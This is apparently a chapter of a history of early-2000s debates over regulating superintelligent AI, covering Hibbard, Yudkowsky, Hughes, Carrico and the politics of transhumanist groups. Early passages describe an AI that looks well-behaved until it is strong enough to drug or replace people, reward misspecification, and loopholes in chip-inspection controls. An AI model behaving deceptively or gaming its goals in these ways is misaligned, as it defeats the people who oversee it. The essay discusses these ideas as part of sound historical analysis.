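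Hibbard proposed watching the hardware to avoid having to read every hacker's code. Although chips are everywhere, few factories make them. Every chip faster than *N*/*M* operations a second would detect when it was part of a large cluster and stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. He suggested 1,000 or 10,000 for *M*, which puts the limit at 10¹² or 10¹¹. This scheme has a gap, because a thousand chips running just under the higher limit would come close to *N* without any of them carrying the detector. Hibbard knew that determined people might find such gaps, and one of his "wild cards" had Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles. But a project of that size would be hard to hide, and he was also counting on police informers.

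Yudkowsky replied the same day and attacked happiness as a goal for AI. He argued that an AI could satisfy the rule by giving everyone a euphoria drug, or by replacing people with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The AI would appear to work while it was too weak to do either, so inspectors would not notice the problem until it was too late. Hibbard answered that any truly intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and worthwhile work. He wrote that he liked hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

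In June 2006 Yudkowsky explained more fully why intelligence would not solve the problem. Suppose a trainer shows an AI fifteen examples: three human smiles marked as good, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. "Human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all fifteen. If the AI later learns to make microscopic smiley faces, it will easily tell them apart from human smiles, but the new examples don't show which rule the trainer meant.

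Hibbard never accepted the smiley-face argument, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he admitted that an AI of the kind he had proposed would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. This is very close to the euphoria drug of 2003. Yudkowsky was therefore right about the rule on happiness, which supports his claim that a plausible-sounding law might require a fatal design.

It is weaker evidence against regulation itself. Chip certificates and inspections could also enforce a different rule, or a ban, and MIRI's draft treaty later relied on similar controls. Yudkowsky said Hibbard's draft demonstrated democracy's "known bugs", but Hibbard had written it alone in three days, whereas a legislature could have consulted Yudkowsky about the mannequins.

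### Fast and slow takeoffs

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the two sides were preparing for different events. He said on 23 May that safeguards like those Hibbard was exploring made sense in a soft takeoff, in which AI improves gradually enough to allow regulation and careful review. He thought much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff, which would leave no time for either. Goertzel expected something in between, a "semi-hard takeoff", and did not find that reassuring.

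Hibbard agreed that timing was important. He thought that the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them, because the machines would need experience to develop good judgement. He thought regulation would be counterproductive in 2003, when no machine came close to real intelligence, and neither man was asking Congress to act immediately.

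A simple calculation shows how much takeoff speed matters. Suppose that regulation would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in a soft takeoff, but add 2 points in a hard one because careless projects would evade the rules and get ahead. If *p* is the probability of a soft takeoff, regulation lowers the risk on average by

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2 percentage points.

This is positive when *p* is above one-sixth, or about 17 per cent. Someone who gives a soft takeoff a 30 per cent chance should want regulation, which would lower the risk by 1.6 points, even though they think a hard takeoff is more than twice as likely. If they gave it only a 10 per cent chance, they should oppose regulation, because it would raise the risk by 0.8 points.

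More generally, if regulation does *b* points of good in a soft takeoff and *h* points of harm in a hard one, it breaks even when the probability of a soft takeoff is *h*/(*b* + *h*). Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about these numbers too. Hibbard thought governments would act too late to matter in a very fast takeoff, which makes *h* zero, so any chance of a soft takeoff would justify regulation. Yudkowsky expected restrictions to give the lead to rogue states and fringe groups, which makes *h* large. He also expected Congress to require designs that did not work, which could make *b* zero or negative, and then no probability of a soft takeoff would justify regulation. Goertzel had identified one cause of the dispute, but Hibbard and Yudkowsky would probably have kept arguing even if they had agreed about takeoff speed.

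Armstrong (2008), in *Slow-fast singularity*, observed that most posts on SL4 tacitly assumed a "blindingly fast" takeoff. He was more worried about a long period in which AIs somewhat above human level improved slowly but might suddenly take off at any time. Governments would then have time to pass laws, but AI companies would obey only the letter of those laws, use their profits to influence politicians, and benefit from competition between countries to regulate least. Armstrong still wanted to try regulation, and suggested a stronger United Nations and a central AI with the power to delete other AIs.

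### Collective Volition and the question of enforcement

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer to the question of who would choose an AI's values. Under this plan, which Hibbard called Collective Volition, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow a list of values written by its programmers. One aim was to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the design, since a faction would gain nothing by building the AI first if it would consult everybody's wishes whoever built it.

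The plan works only if the people in control keep to it. A government that captured the project could change whose wishes counted, so governments would still have a reason to capture it. Predicting what people would want is also different from asking them, and the public would have no vote on whether to start the project.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the theory an improvement because it no longer relied on the undefined words he had complained about. But he thought its advice to ignore politics made sense only if the institute built AI first, and he saw little hope of it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if the institute won, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said this had happened in 1977 to George Davida,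 a Milwaukee professor who had tried to patent an encryption device.

He also pointed out that humanity's wishes might never converge, in which case the institute's AI would decide not to create any superintelligent minds. This rule is cautious, but it would not stop other projects from creating them.

Hibbard returned to the subject in May 2006, just before the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that no speaker seemed likely to argue for regulation and asked why the organisers had not invited James Hughes, the technoprogressive sociologist. Hughes strongly agreed that regulation had received too little attention, and added that moderate rules might prevent calls for a complete ban. The organisers did invite an opponent, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted such a ban.

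At another correspondent's suggestion, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. He also asked how, if not, anyone would enforce the institute's design except through government.

*Creating Friendly AI* had also suggested persuading other projects to adopt the institute's methods. But Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that he would be astonished if he could get even people who were eager to learn and spent a lot of time on it to understand those methods. If persuasion was that unlikely to work, the institute had little choice but to build superintelligent AI before the other projects did. Hibbard had found a weakness in the plan, and Legg made a similar objection two years later.

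### Disagreement and disdain

Hibbard ended his web page about the dispute by accusing the institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". He said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He warned that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery when they gain power. He linked to two messages from SL4 as evidence.

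One was by Samantha Atkins, who wrote that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She found Hibbard's faith in them touching. Her message is plainly contemptuous, but one member's message is weak evidence about the institute.

The other came from Yudkowsky's reply to the draft regulation. "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility", he wrote, and "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He was complaining more about overconfident legislators than ignorant voters, and he had a point, since a vote cannot make an unsafe design safe. But this rebuts only the argument that governments are competent. Hibbard had also argued that anyone who respected people enough to want a safe Singularity for them should respect them enough to get their consent. Yudkowsky's remarks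 don't address that argument, and they show some disdain for the process by which people would give or refuse consent.

The exchange was therefore a reasoned disagreement about AI that also showed disdain for democratic politics. Yudkowsky's case did not depend on that disdain, because someone with great respect for voters could still believe that inspectors cannot recognise a safe design and that a hard takeoff would leave them no time to try. But he thought regulating AI would be harmful, not just a low priority, which supports the charge that singularitarians dismissed political reform, at least where AI was concerned.

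Yudkowsky's low opinion of the public extended to scientists and academics. In 2001 he had dismissed the idea of a committee of "elderly but distinguished scientists", and in 2006 he wrote that most AI academics had trouble understanding AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. He was also critical of his own work. He admitted to Hibbard in 2003 that it was alarming not to have a full specification for a Friendly AI, and three years later he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct. These admissions make him look less arrogant, but they would hardly have reassured anyone who had to depend on his judgement.

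Yudkowsky treated Hibbard better than his remarks about Congress might suggest. In June 2006 Hibbard objected that a chapter Yudkowsky was writing for a book edited by Bostrom used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of failure and ignored his later work. Yudkowsky would not replace the quotation, but he offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal and asked others on the mailing lists what would be fair. He later asked Hibbard to put a reply online before the book went to press, so that the link would not lead to a blank page.

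The two sides eventually worked together when Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote an article with Hibbard. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) recommended studying theoretical models of future AI to plan for safety, because current methods could test only existing systems. It appeared in a leading computer science magazine, and MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2014). The two men agreed on the technical problem, but their article did not address who should regulate AI.

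## The conflict with left-wing transhumanists, 2002–2012

James Hughes, whom Hibbard had wanted to hear at the 2006 Singularity Summit, began arguing with the singularitarians in 2002. He taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, and later became the WTA's executive director. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) traced the transhumanist movement to the internet culture of white, affluent American men, most of whom distrusted the state. He thought transhumanists would never win mass support unless they accepted democratic institutions and wanted governments to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly shared.

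Hughes thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it did "not require any specific collective action". It offered rescue to technology enthusiasts who had little power. He wrote that it would raise a "techno-savvy elite" while probably wiping out everyone else, so an extropian's best insurance was to keep up with the latest technology and become more than human in time.

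Hughes cited a poll of extropians from early 2002, in which 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists and only 21 per cent expected no single event to reshape humanity's future. On average, respondents expected the next great upheaval in 2017. These figures show that both views were common on the mailing list, but not that one attracted people to the other. If 79 per cent expected an upheaval and the two views were unrelated, about 44 per cent of respondents would have held both (0.56 × 0.79). He would have needed to show that libertarians were more likely than other extropians to expect a Singularity.

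His evidence about the elite was a remark by Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher whom he described as a member of the extropians' board. Moravec had said that the social effects of robots were largely irrelevant because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". The remark is callous, but Moravec was talking about people in general and did not mention a technical elite escaping. He was also not speaking for the Singularity Institute.

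### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered a draft of the paper almost line by line on 6 January 2002. Hughes had written that extropians dismissed the dangers of new technology, and that their faith in a Singularity made this easier to understand. Yudkowsky replied that he had probably been the most worried participant in debates about how to guard against "goo", runaway machines that copy themselves.

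He also said that Hughes had the wrong definition of the singularity. Hughes described a sudden break in social life caused by genetics, computing and nanotechnology together, but the Singularity Institute cared about nanotechnology only as a possible means to greater-than-human intelligence. Hughes also described Vinge as writing only about AI, when Vinge had meant greater-than-human intelligence of any kind.

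Yudkowsky called the comparison with religion "extreme fighting words" in a group that prided itself on being rational. He said the scholar Hughes cited for it had mentioned the Singularity only in passing and had given no evidence of a religious origin. He added that people believed in winged angels long before the Wright brothers, and this did not stop the brothers from flying. He therefore argued that Hughes had to address the technical arguments before explaining belief in the Singularity as religious fervour.

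Yudkowsky complained that Hughes meant to criticize right-wing extropians but was criticizing a separate group. Its members included people Hughes would have considered good progressives, such as Ben Goertzel and the writer Damien Broderick. Yudkowsky answered the claim that the Singularity required no collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?"

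The institute's staff were acting collectively, but Hughes was more concerned with collective action by the public. Under the institute's plan, nobody outside it had to vote, organise or pay taxes to bring the Singularity about. Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard a year later confirmed that he did not want the public to act through its governments.

Yudkowsky had a better answer to the charge about the elite. He pointed to the institute's publications, to the *Principles* with their rule of Globalism, and to the humanitarian reasons that most members gave for joining. He could think of only two people, one of them a contributor named D. den Otter, who had spoken of surviving the Singularity by getting ahead of everyone else. He wrote that such people soon ended up on the margins of Singularity groups because, by their own account, they had no interest in group action.

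This account comes from the movement's leader, who was relying on memory. It covers only people who spoke openly, so it would miss anyone who secretly planned to save himself. Yudkowsky also says that the loners drifted away because they would not cooperate, not that the group expelled them for selfishness. But Hughes named no singularitarian activist who wanted a private Singularity.

By March, Hughes had made at least one concession. In the draft, he had traced the Singularity idea to religious hopes for a new age. In the revised paper, he wrote that, among such movements, belief in the Singularity was uniquely grounded in rational argument about measurable trends, though its popularity also came from the appeal of apocalypse and redemption. He kept the passages about collective action and the elite. He also gave Kurzweil as his example of a singularitarian, which blurred the distinction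 Yudkowsky had asked him to make.

### Fatalism and faith in a rescuer

Hughes later developed the comparison with religion into a theory of how people misjudge catastrophes in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008). He defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, with a redeemer who casts down the wicked and raises the righteous. He found it in early Christianity, in Chinese peasant revolts and, in secular form, in revolutionary socialism and fascism. The essay appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which also contained the Yudkowsky chapter that Hibbard had complained about.

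Hughes argued that each type of millennialism has its own biases, which can lead believers to overestimate or underestimate a danger, become fatalistic about it, or choose the wrong way to reduce it. For example, people who believe technological progress will solve everything on schedule have no reason to campaign about anything. People who believe only a redeemer can prevent disaster will put their effort into helping the redeemer and neglect ordinary precautions.

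He considered the Singularity Institute a case of "messianic" millennialism. In 2012 he described its attempt to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from hostile machines as magical thinking. His view had changed considerably since his 2002 paper, which said that the Singularity required no collective action. He now accepted that the institute was trying to do something, but objected that it expected a few programmers and their machine to do what he thought public policy should do.

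The comparison is easy to support as a description. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, went further in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, arguing that beliefs about transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds come from Jewish and Christian ideas about the apocalypse. But even a correct history of a belief does not show whether it is true. A person might become interested in AI because it sounds like salvation and then find good engineering reasons to expect it.

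A forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy is still some evidence of error if people are more likely to believe false forecasts when they promise salvation. Suppose a reader would give a forecast a 40 per cent chance, or odds of 2 to 3, on the technical arguments alone. If false forecasts resemble religious prophecies twice as often as true ones do, noticing the resemblance should halve the odds to 1 to 3, or a 25 per cent chance. The reduction is substantial but far from enough to refute the forecast. It should be smaller for a reader who has already found and discounted the wishful steps in the technical arguments.

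Hughes's theory allows for both too much fear and too little, so it cannot show by itself which mistake a particular group is making. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a later essay, has the same problem. It argues that religious narratives led the philosopher Toby Ord to overemphasise the danger from AI, but establishing this requires an independent estimate of the danger.

The singularitarians' actions are a better test. The charge of fatalism does not fit the Singularity Institute, whose founder, Yudkowsky, had criticised Kurzweil for leaving people nothing to do. The charge of faith in a rescuer fits better. Yudkowsky was able to change his mind, since he gave up his early faith in the goodness of superintelligence, a comforting doctrine that few believers would abandon. But both before and after that change, his solution was for the institute to build a superintelligence. Hughes's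 theory would predict this attachment to one solution. It was a mistake if the institute had little chance of building the machine first, as Hibbard and Legg argued without relying on a comparison with religion.

Hughes took part in the study of catastrophe himself. He presented the same theory in *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (Hughes, 2008) at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. He wanted people to remove the religious baggage from such fears so that they could assess the real dangers and support sensible policies.

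### The politics of the WTA's members

Hughes surveyed the WTA's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and the results show that libertarians were far from a majority. In January 2006 he was answering the opposite complaint, that the association was socialist. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, published figures that add up as follows:

| Members' description of their politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
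| Socialists, left anarchists and communists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressives, greens, social democrats, US liberals and radicals | 21% | 21% |
| Libertarians, including "European liberals" | 23% | 22% |
| Conservatives, Christian Democrats and the far right | 4% | 2% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Advocates of some future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Hughes pointed out that the left as a whole came to less than 40 per cent. In 2012, when he was accusing libertarians of having taken over the association, he wrote that the left had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives two to one in the three surveys. The earlier figures do not quite support this, since the left led by 35 to 27 in 2003 (about 1.3 to 1) and by 38 to 24 in 2005 (about 1.6 to 1).

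The ratio depends on how the "European liberals" are classified, because in Europe "liberal" can mean anything from a supporter of free markets to a centrist. Without them, the left led by 35 to 21 in 2003 and by 38 to 17 in 2005, so the ratio was more than two to one in the second survey. Respondents to the 2007 survey may have leaned further left, and 16 per cent of them chose the new label "technoprogressive". Hughes was right that the left was the larger camp, but it was not a majority in 2003 or 2005.

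*Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reported that 90 per cent of respondents to the 2007 survey were male and that almost a third expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds, a critic of transhumanism, concluded that many members were happy to promote technologies that they expected to do great harm. That does not follow, since people who expect an upheaval may join to make it less harmful. The answers do suggest that only a minority of WTA members expected a Singularity, and that Hughes exaggerated in 2002 when he attributed this expectation to most transhumanists.

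Many on the left did not object to singularitarians. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013) reported that 40 per cent of technoprogressives in a later survey were indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism, as were all the leftists who were not transhumanists. This implies that the other 60 per cent of technoprogressives were neither. Hughes explained the distrust among the rest by comparing singularitarians to believers who see no point in redistributing wealth or cutting carbon emissions because the Kingdom of Heaven is near.

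### The 2009 board election

Hughes wrote in 2012 that libertarians and singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the WTA, by then using the name Humanity+. He said they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman. Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, led a project to found independent communities at sea. Hughes added that Peter Thiel's money had since helped the victors dominate organised transhumanism.

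Hughes was one of those who left the board, so his account needs checking against the records. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008) gave the rules. Anyone who paid dues could stand for election and vote. The five candidates with the most votes would serve for two years, and the next two for one. Hughes, as secretary, collected the candidates' statements.

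The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) listed eight winners, one more than the rules allowed. Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra won two-year seats, and Patri Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder won one-year seats. Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder were associated with IEET, the technoprogressives' institute, although Goertzel is hard to assign to a side because he also worked with the Singularity Institute. Under the published rules, Friedman must have received fewer votes than Dvorsky and LaTorra, which would be surprising if a campaign had just driven out the left.

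Hughes also stayed on. In August 2009 he sent out a press release for the organisation, to which Clement (2009) replied in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+*. The break came the following January, when IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" after eight years of service. Dvorsky was only halfway through his two-year term. Goertzel and LaTorra stayed, with Goertzel as chair. One commenter on the announcement called the departures a formal "divorce" and hoped Humanity+ would now concentrate on "radical and visionary futurism".

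The two camps were less separate than Hughes suggested. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) lists Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, as a candidate. Another candidate, Natasha Vita-More, was a former president of the Extropy Institute and a fellow of IEET, which published her statement and pointed its readers to it.

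Judging by these records, Hughes probably confused two elections. In January 2009 the board became more mixed, and a year later four of its members left, including the most prominent technoprogressives. They may have felt pushed out even if the records don't mention it, since organisations rarely mention quarrels when they thank people for their service. There may also have been a campaign that the surviving records do not show, since candidates can recruit friends as voters without leaving any public record.

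Some libertarians did want a change. While members were voting, Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) complained that the organisation had become too concerned with policy, government and control. The blogger, who supported longevity research, preferred "suitably outrageous extremes, freedom, and getting things done directly". This was a real disagreement about strategy, which dissatisfied members were entitled to settle by voting.

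The episode also fits poorly with the charge of isolationism. If singularitarians did organise to win seats on a larger association's board, they were taking part in its politics, though Hughes did not welcome it. The episode gives more support to the charge that they dismissed reform, since the people who left were those most interested in regulation and equal access.

### Thiel's money

The left had reason to worry about Thiel. He was the Singularity Institute's main backer and also funded seasteading, research on ageing and libertarian election campaigns. io9's *Are Libertarian Futurists Stuck in the Nineteenth Century?* reported a 2009 quarrel among futurists over an essay in which Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He blamed the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, because libertarians found it hard to win over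 either group.

Yudkowsky had set out his objections to AI regulation by 2001, before Thiel became a supporter, so Thiel's money cannot have caused them. The money could still have helped people with those views hire staff and hold conferences while their opponents could not. Thiel's influence on the vote is harder to establish than his influence on the Singularity Institute, because Hughes gave no figures to show that the money decided the outcome in Humanity+, and Thiel does not appear in any of the election records.

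### Carrico's case against futurism

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, was a friend of Hughes but criticized transhumanism more harshly. Hughes wanted to keep transhumanism and change its politics, while Carrico thought its promises were anti-democratic no matter who made them.

In 2007 Carrico divided this criticism into four charges against what he called "superlative" futurism. Its followers, he argued, identify so strongly with one imagined future that they cut themselves off from other people. They appoint themselves experts on where technology should go, which devalues public debate. In his view, they also treat progress as an accumulation of inventions that happens by itself, regardless of who controls it. Finally, they expect that enough inventions will free everyone without groups with different interests having to bargain. He concluded that these habits would defeat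 even a transhumanist who sincerely wanted more democracy.

Carrico found examples in a journalist's report on a WTA conference in Chicago. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had told the reporter that "the masses don't have any clear-cut goals or purpose" and that only scientists would know what to do with eternal life. Kurzweil had told the audience that he did not recall a vote on whether there should be an internet. One commenter agreed that Minsky was being elitist but denied that this was typical of people who wanted longer lives. He defended Kurzweil by arguing that the internet was bound to come but that activists could still change its rules.

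Carrico's *A Superlative Schema* (2007) also compared futurism with religion, matching superintelligence with God's knowledge, superhuman powers and lifespans with God's power, and limitless wealth with God's goodness. It then matched each with something people already produce together: reliable knowledge from researchers who check one another, health from medical care that people consent to, and prosperity from public investment and private enterprise. In his view, futurists depend on these shared achievements while imagining that a machine will make them unnecessary.

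Carrico developed the political side in a later article, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), arguing that there is no such thing as "technology" in general, only particular inventions that help some people and harm others. Talk of "enhancement" likewise hides disagreement about what counts as an improvement, and for whom. A drug may improve an athlete's performance, but few people want to be athletes, and those who do may damage their health by taking it. Futurists who call something an improvement without saying whom it helps and what harm it may do leave out the political question.

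Carrico was therefore unimpressed by left-wing transhumanists. In 2007 he predicted that rich donors would favor the movement's technocratic wing, and that its democrats would end up lending respectability to their opponents. Carrico (2009), in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult*, mocked Hughes for defending a supposedly more progressive version of the same thing. The departures from the Humanity+ board a year later partly confirmed the prediction. But Hughes and his allies left and kept their own institute, which suggests they were unwilling to play the role Carrico had predicted for them.

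### Replies from Tarleton and "Utilitarian"

Nick Tarleton, a singularitarian who said that the movement had once sounded like a cult to him too, replied in September 2007. Carrico (2007) reported in *Still More on Superlativity* that Tarleton thought the critique overlooked how much advanced AI or nanotechnology might let a small group achieve without wider social support. Tarleton said that how likely this was depended largely on technical questions. If the chance was significant, he argued, a person could sensibly work on AI and leave politics to others, since plenty of people were already involved in it. He agreed that ideas which sound religious are usually wrong, but added that there could be exceptions.

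Carrico doubted that any fringe group could bring about the future it wanted by its own efforts. He compared technical debates about superintelligence to monks' arguments over how many angels fit on a pin, which can be clever and rigorous without being about anything. He worried more about the present, arguing that promises of salvation and warnings of doom made people accept militarism, corporate power and rule by experts long before any superintelligence appeared.

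Tarleton explained why a small group might be able to bypass politics, while Carrico objected partly that nobody should. If Tarleton was right, the democratic objection is more serious, because a few people could impose a future on everyone else. But Carrico could not use that argument while insisting that such a group would fail. Hibbard had already made a stronger case than either of them by defending democracy while taking superintelligence seriously.

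Another commenter, who signed as "Utilitarian", replied in ten points that October in the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (Carrico, 2007). He conceded that talk of literal immortality was nonsense, that nanotechnology enthusiasts underrated politics, and that many transhumanists paid too little attention to mainstream doubts about their forecasts. He also thought Goertzel's estimate that five million dollars could produce a Singularity was ridiculous.

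"Utilitarian" argued that the comparison with religion settled nothing. People turn to both homeopathy and antibiotics out of the same wish to be healed, he wrote, so the only way to tell them apart is to examine whether they work. He also suspected that the dispute was partly about values. Carrico treated democracy as good in itself, while "Utilitarian" valued it for its results and gave much greater weight to preventing human extinction. Carrico answered that he objected to experts who used such risks to justify more police powers and military spending, not to democratic debate about them.

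In the exchange, "Utilitarian" said that the Singularity Institute could succeed only if it attracted many of the world's ablest people, after which Yudkowsky's contribution would hardly matter. If its staff proved less competent than he believed, he would give his money elsewhere, perhaps to fund university posts in machine ethics. He also offered to pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions. Another regular on the blog called the appeal to the world's best brains "cultspeak". But cult members do not normally describe their leader as replaceable, and offering to survey outside experts is the opposite of insular. The proposal was still elitist in that it relied on exceptional talent, and it gave the public no particular role.

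Carrico put the chance of anyone building a superintelligent AI close to zero, and would not discuss dates until its advocates could explain what they meant by "intelligent". That estimate looks much worse now that AI systems match experts at many kinds of intellectual work. This weakens his advice to ignore the technical questions, which depended on the estimate, but not his criticism of how people talk about technology.

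### Yudkowsky on competent elites

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published an essay, "Competent Elites", that seemed to confirm the worst of what Carrico had said about the movement. He wrote that he had been surprised to find that successful people were often very able. He had expected venture capitalists to be "fools in business suits", but then heard one, Steve Jurvetson, criticise a comparison between nanotechnology defences and the immune system better than he could have himself. At a private gathering of chief executives and hedge-fund traders, he found the guests much quicker than average people and readier to accept suggestions, and they seemed to him "happier and more alive".

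He concluded that most people could not do an executive's job, which he thought required an unusual ability to work without a superior to correct mistakes. He placed the members of Congress he had met on the same level as partners at lesser investment firms, below the hedge-fund people. He also thought it made sense for elites to talk mainly to one another, because a stranger was less likely to be interesting.

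Yudkowsky admitted that his sample was "extremely biased", since he had met only people who came to futurist events or wanted to invite him to theirs. One reader objected that he was judging ability by how people sounded and should have looked at what they had achieved. Another noted that chief executives get their jobs partly by seeming clever and inspiring, so a conversation tests the same skill that companies select them for. Yudkowsky had experienced this difficulty himself with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who struck him as formidable even though he rejected Brooks's theories and could not say what had impressed him.

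Carrico (2016) attacked the essay line by line as a celebration of rule by the rich. He suggested that the guests talked fast because they were salesmen and agreed with one another because they were networking. These are fair explanations, and Yudkowsky had no evidence against them. Carrico also claimed that such contempt for ordinary lives would eventually lead to genocide, and that Yudkowsky had never qualified what he wrote. But the essay contains several qualifications, and in the comments Yudkowsky accepted that he might have met an unrepresentative set of investors. He did not say that the rich should govern or that their lives were worth more than other people's. He ended by calling the inequality "hideously unfair" and saying he hoped to fix it.

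The essay is better evidence of Yudkowsky's attitude than of a plan. It shows that he believed people differ greatly in ability and that he was easily impressed by people who had money and talked well. He also admitted that outsiders he had once scorned were highly competent, which counts against the claim that singularitarians thought only they themselves were. But he did not extend this respect to ordinary AI researchers. He recalled talking to some at a mainstream conference he once attended, reading some of their papers, and finding them so far below the famous names that he left early.

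## The Singularity Institute and its outside critics, 2008–2013

From about 2008 the Singularity Institute attracted friendlier critics among scientists, possible donors and regular readers of LessWrong. They doubted the institute's ability to work on superintelligence, but most did not object in principle to a small private group doing so. Hibbard and Hughes had asked who gave the institute the right to act for everyone, and no achievements could have satisfied them. The newer critics wanted evidence of competence, which the institute could in theory supply.

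### Aaronson on the problems of the present

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist with a popular blog, read Kurzweil's book in 2008 and agreed with a good deal of it. He thought the harm suffering did outweighed any benefit to people's characters, and he saw nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature. But in *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) argued that a possible Singularity did not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change, or to help Democrats win elections.

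He gave several reasons for not spending his own life on the subject. Science had not yet answered much easier questions that would have to come first, and people who pursue a very distant goal often discover along the way that it was the wrong one. He also guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, which now looks badly wrong.

His conclusion holds even though the forecast was bad. Worley had written in the guide that a Singularity would make many other advances moot. Suppose an anti-poverty programme would do the same amount of good every year for 50 years, and there is an even chance that a Singularity will make it unnecessary after 25. On average it will be useful for 37.5 years (½ × 50 + ½ × 25), so it keeps three-quarters of its value. Even if the Singularity were certain to come in 25 years, the programme would keep half. A singularitarian can still argue that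 work on AI is worth more because the stakes are higher, but reform would then be a lower priority that is still worth pursuing.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flying machines had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. He did not address the point about poverty, but another commenter, Mitchell Porter, did. Porter thought humanity could not wait until everyone's well-being was secure before dealing with advanced technology, so people should divide the work according to what was most important and what they were best equipped to do.

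Aaronson had said almost the same thing. He found nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, just as others should arguably worry about asteroids, and he thought their work reduced the need for everyone else to worry about it. On this view, a group that works only on AI is specializing, which does not make it isolationist.

### Sinick on self-importance

Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics, wrote four critical posts on LessWrong in August 2010 under the name multifoliaterose. In the first, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (Sinick, 2010), he argued that a speaker people do not believe can make them less willing to think about existential risk. He wrote that most of the clever people he had met who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find Yudkowsky's claims credible.

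Sinick's main example was Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the task of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up, and Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could do that. The remark makes Hughes's description of the institute as "messianic" understandable. It is also good evidence for the charge that singularitarians thought only they were competent, although Yudkowsky was describing a shortage of successors and did not say he would turn one away.

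Sinick concluded that giving money to the institute probably did harm. He advised donors to withhold donations until the institute required its staff to stop making claims that people could not believe. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, thought its overall effect on public interest in existential risk was positive.

Vassar's reported answer is more troubling than the original remark. As Sinick understood it, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having. Sinick warned that he might have misunderstood and asked Vassar to state his position publicly. If the report was accurate, the institute's president had a reason to ignore everyone who left, because he saw leaving as a sign of irrationality. This reasoning can leave a group very isolated even if it never refuses to work with anyone.

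In his second post, Sinick complained that the institute ranked AI above other dangers, such as engineered diseases, without publishing a numerical comparison. He also objected to an appeal to authority by Yudkowsky. A reader had asked why so few clever people shared the institute's fears, and Yudkowsky had answered that the reader's friends would prove to be far below LessWrong's standards of rationality. Sinick's counterexample was Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who gave up his post to campaign for humanity's survival. Grothendieck knew so little about politics that he asked whether France would no longer have a president when the 1965 French presidential election went to a second round.

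Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had claimed unusual rationality, which is different from intelligence. The distinction is reasonable, but the institute still needed to show that its staff were unusually rational.

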